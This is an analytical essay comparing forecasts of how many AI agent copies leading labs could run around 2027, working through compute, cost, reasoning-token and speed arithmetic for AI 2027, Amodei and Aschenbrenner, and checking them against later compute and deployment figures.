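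2.16 million ÷ 400,000 × 300,000 × 10 = about 16 million copies

That estimate probably overstates how many copies ordinary chips could run, and customers would also be using other models. Even at a tenth of that number, more copies would be working for customers than on OpenBrain's own research.

### A milestone with a count built in

The story calls Agent-3 a superhuman coder, and the definition of that term includes a number of copies. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) applies the term to an AI system only if the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed is measured by finished tasks, so an agent that thinks 30 times as fast but wastes half its effort doesn't qualify. The definition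 doesn't cover choosing which experiments to run, so a superhuman coder need not be a human-level AI in the sense of a skilled remote worker.

A company with 1,000 research engineers would need 30,000 such agents, which would do the work of 900,000 of its best engineers. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, which meets the definition for a company with up to 1,667 research engineers. It seems plausible that OpenBrain is within that limit, since AI Futures Project likens its security in early 2026 to that of a technology company with about 3,000 staff.

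Because of this definition, the story's first large count describes a time after the first human-level coder appears. In Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, the superhuman coder follows a system that does the same work at the cost and speed of a person. They estimate how long it would take to make that earlier system 30 times cheaper and faster. Lifland's median is 6.9 months and Jurkovic's is 6, while forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected 13.5.

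Dean's spending figures imply few copies of that earlier system. In his scenario, the leading company spends $20 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2027, and 5% of that is $1 billion. At $150 an hour, the wage METR used for the NanoGPT comparison, $1 billion buys 6.7 million hours of work. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so the company could run about 3,000 copies around the clock at human speed. At the higher wage of the best engineers, it could run fewer.

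The same method gives the price of Agent-3's work. Six percent of $20 billion is $1.2 billion, and 50,000 coders working at 30 times normal speed for 2,190 hours do 3.3 billion hours of work:

$1.2 billion ÷ 3.3 billion hours = about $0.37 per hour

In Ord's 2025 estimates, only the cheapest models came near that price, and only on the tasks that suited them best. GPT-5's work on 45-minute tasks cost about 35 times as much. Part of that gap is the seller's margin, and costs should fall a good deal by 2027. But the scenario assumes that Agent-3 can do the best engineers' work on projects of any length for less than any of those models cost on short tasks.

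A median of 6.9 months also looks short for a 30-fold fall in cost, since it implies a rate of about 370-fold a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland quote an average of 50-fold a year for existing abilities, from Epoch AI, and at that rate the fall would take 10 months. It would take 16 months at the 13-fold rate in Epoch AI's later work, and about three years at threefold, the estimate for better algorithms alone. Lifland's 80% interval of 1 to 48 months covers all of these, and costs could fall faster if AI systems do some of the research. The slower rates would mean a longer period with thousands of human-level coders before there are hundreds of thousands.

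### How much reasoning the count includes

AI 2027 doesn't state a reasoning multiplier, but its counts imply one. Its 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 coders, so each coder takes four copies. In a note on the same passage, however, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an average of about eight copies per coder, some of which may be smaller models handling parts of the task. At that ratio, 200,000 copies would do the work of only 25,000 coders. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't resolve this twofold difference in the notes.

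Each copy thinks at 30 times human speed, or 400 tokens a second, and the group of copies finishes tasks 30 times as fast as a person. The number of tokens behind each second of human work is therefore:

4 copies × 400 ÷ 30 = 53 tokens, or 8 copies × 400 ÷ 30 = 107 tokens

This comes to between 190,000 and 380,000 tokens per hour of human work. Epoch AI's median for GPT-5, a 2025 model, implies 340,000 on software tasks of about an hour. AI 2027's count therefore allows for about that much reasoning, but not for the first superhuman coder needing much more.

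In AI 2027, Agent-3 uses two techniques that, if both worked, might let it finish a task in fewer steps than GPT-5 needs tokens. OpenBrain repeatedly distils the results of long thinking into the model, a method Ord was doubtful about for language models. Agent-3 also carries its thoughts forward as long lists of numbers instead of words, which could pass on over 1,000 times as much information per step. AI 2027 says its writers knew of no leading company that had put the second technique into its best models, and that the first AI systems to automate research might still think in English.

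Some of OpenBrain's tasks do get heavy reasoning. In another note, Kokotajlo and Lifland have Agent-3 decide how much effort each task deserves, and the most important tasks get longer thinking, search or many attempts. They don't estimate how much of the 6% this would use.

The next table starts from the compute forecast's 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second and increases the number of tokens needed per task. The extra tokens go into parallel attempts, so each task still runs at full speed.

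| Reasoning multiplier | Separate tasks at once | Best-coder equivalents, four copies each | Best-coder equivalents, eight copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as published | 300,000 | 1.3 million | 650,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 130,000 | 65,000 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 13,000 | 6,500 |

The second column counts one copy as one task at the published level, before grouping copies into coders. If the extra tokens went into longer chains of thought instead, all 300,000 copies would keep working, but their effective speed would fall from 17 times human speed to 1.7 and then 0.17 times.

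With a multiplier of 10, the story's 50,000 fast coders would fall to 5,000. OpenBrain would still have far more coding labour than the leading laboratories' combined staff of about 10,000, but Agent-3 would no longer count as a superhuman coder in March 2027, because 5,000 copies meet that definition only for a company with fewer than 167 research engineers. If costs fell 50-fold a year, OpenBrain would need about seven more months to make up the difference. If they fell 13-fold a year, it would need about eleven.

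### Amodei's millions and Aschenbrenner's 100 million

Amodei's figure is older than AI 2027. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances" of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matched the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. He didn't show a calculation. He repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The 50 million is an illustration, though 5 million instances at ten times human speed would also be equivalent to 50 million people working at human speed.

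Whether a training cluster could run millions of instances depends on the model. With the hypothetical model of 500 billion active parameters and 20% utilisation, 1 million copies running at ten times the human thinking speed assumed in AI 2027 would generate 133 million tokens a second. They would need about 340,000 H100e, less than Amazon's Rainier campus had at the end of 2025. At 100 times human speed, they would need 3.4 million H100e, twice OpenAI's whole fleet at that time. With AI 2027's 10-trillion-parameter model, 1 million copies would need 6.7 million H100e even at ten times human speed. The lower end of Amodei's range is reasonable for a model of moderate size, but running millions of copies at 100 times human speed would need a much larger cluster than any in the 2025 figures.

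Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much higher number in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected fleets of tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027 (the A100, Nvidia's chip before the H100, is about a third as fast). He took a rent of $1 per chip-hour and GPT-4's price of 3 cents per 1,000 tokens, so each chip-hour buys about 33,000 tokens. With 30 million chips, that gives:

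30 million × 33,000 = about 1 trillion tokens per hour

He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing the trillion tokens an hour by 6,000 gives somewhat under 200 million researchers. He kept half the chips for experiments, which leaves about 100 million. He added that the company could instead run about 1 million researchers at 100 times human speed.

| Forecast | Compute assumed | Share running copies | Speed | Allowance for reasoning | Count |
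|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's story, March 2027 | 7 million H100e | 6% | 30× human | 4 to 8 copies per coder | 200,000 copies |
| AI 2027's compute forecast, early 2027 | 7 million H100e | 6% | 17× | As in the story | 300,000 copies |
| AI 2027's compute forecast, late 2027 | 15 million H100e | 6% | 32× | No separate figure | 600,000 copies |
| AI 2027's summary, end of 2027 | 15–20 million H100e | 6% | 50× | No separate figure | 1 million copies |
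| Amodei, about 2027 | One training cluster, size not given | All of it | 10–100× | None stated | "Millions" of copies |
| Aschenbrenner, 2027 | About 10 million H100e | Half | Human pace | None; 6,000 tokens per hour | 100 million workers |

Most of the gap between AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner comes from the last three columns. Aschenbrenner counts workers, while AI 2027 counts copies, and its 200,000 copies do the work of 1.5 million workers. He also assumes about twelve times as much hardware for running copies. But his 6,000 tokens per hour represents one person's inner speech, and is low even for that, since Epoch AI puts the pace of thinking at 30,000. If each worker needed the 340,000 tokens per hour implied by Epoch AI's median, his half trillion tokens per hour would supply 1.5 million workers, the same as in AI 2027. If each needed ten times as much reasoning as that, it would supply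 150,000.

The agreement at 1.5 million is partly luck. AI 2027 gets about six times as many tokens a second from each H100e as Aschenbrenner does, even with a far larger model, because it assumes specialized chips running near their limit. Aschenbrenner used a 2023 retail price, which includes a profit margin and reflects older, less efficient software.

### Compute projections against what happened

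Dean's hardware projections have held up well so far. He and Epoch AI both measure chips against the H100, so their figures are roughly comparable.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| World stock, mid-2026 | About 27 million, by interpolation | About 31 million sold |
| Leading company, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million (9% of the world's stock) | OpenAI, 1.74 million |
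| Leading company's power, end of 2025 | 2 gigawatts | OpenAI, 1.9 gigawatts |
| Leading company's power, end of 2026 | 6 gigawatts | Forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts |

The story's compute figures are less reliable than the compute forecast's. One note puts OpenBrain's compute at 2.5 million H100e in late 2025, over 40% more than OpenAI had. Another puts the project's compute at 100 million H100e in September 2027, which is the forecast's figure for the whole world at the end of that year. The copy counts don't depend on either figure.

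Dean's forecast of how compute would be divided has a mixed record. Dean expected serving customers to take 30% of compute in 2025 and 28% in 2026. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, though some of that may have been for its own staff. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026. The assumptions that most affect the copy counts, the in-house chip and the 10-trillion-parameter model that can replace the best engineers, are about 2027.

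The dates in AI 2027 have changed more than its copy counts. The AI Futures Project's forum copy of April 2025 and the later website both give 200,000, 250,000 and 300,000 copies. In May 2025, Lifland updated his two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive, moving one median from 2027 to 2029 and the other from 2028 to 2030. In July the authors added a note to AI 2027 saying that further changes had pushed the median back by a year and a half, but that 2027 was still a serious possibility. In December Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a programming error that had overstated how much early AI systems would speed up research, which shifted the forecast by about nine months, and pointed readers to a new model.

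If the first superhuman coder arrived later, more copies of it could probably run at once. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, so a delay of a year and a half would multiply it by about six. The number of copies would grow by less if chip production slowed after 2027, as Dean expects, or if the coder turned out to be a larger model.

### Agents already at work in laboratories

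In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, about a seventh of OpenBrain's 200,000. If Anthropic had 1,000 research engineers (a hypothetical number), it would already have the 30 agents per engineer that the definition of a superhuman coder requires.

But those agents don't each finish work 30 times as fast as the best engineer, and many don't replace a person at all. An agent counts as running while it waits for a test to finish or for someone to approve its next step. Several agents may attempt the same problem, with only one result kept. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes an "automated research intern" that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, while people choose what to work on. People also write the instructions, step in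 when an agent goes wrong and check the result, and counting agents attributes that work to the AI.

Token use gives a rough conversion from agents to human workers. If each of the 30,000 agents wrote 50 tokens a second without pause, they would produce 1.5 million tokens a second. At 94 tokens per second of human work, that equals about 16,000 people. If the agents spent nine tenths of their time waiting, they would equal about 1,600 people. Both figures assume that the agents can do all the work, so the time people spend directing and checking them must still be subtracted.

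The number of agents probably stays at 30,000 because the company lacks more work that they can finish without a person's help, not because it lacks chips. At eight copies per H100e, the agents would occupy 3,750 H100e, or 0.3% of the fleet Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Even if long contexts meant that each agent needed a whole H100, they would occupy only 2.5%.
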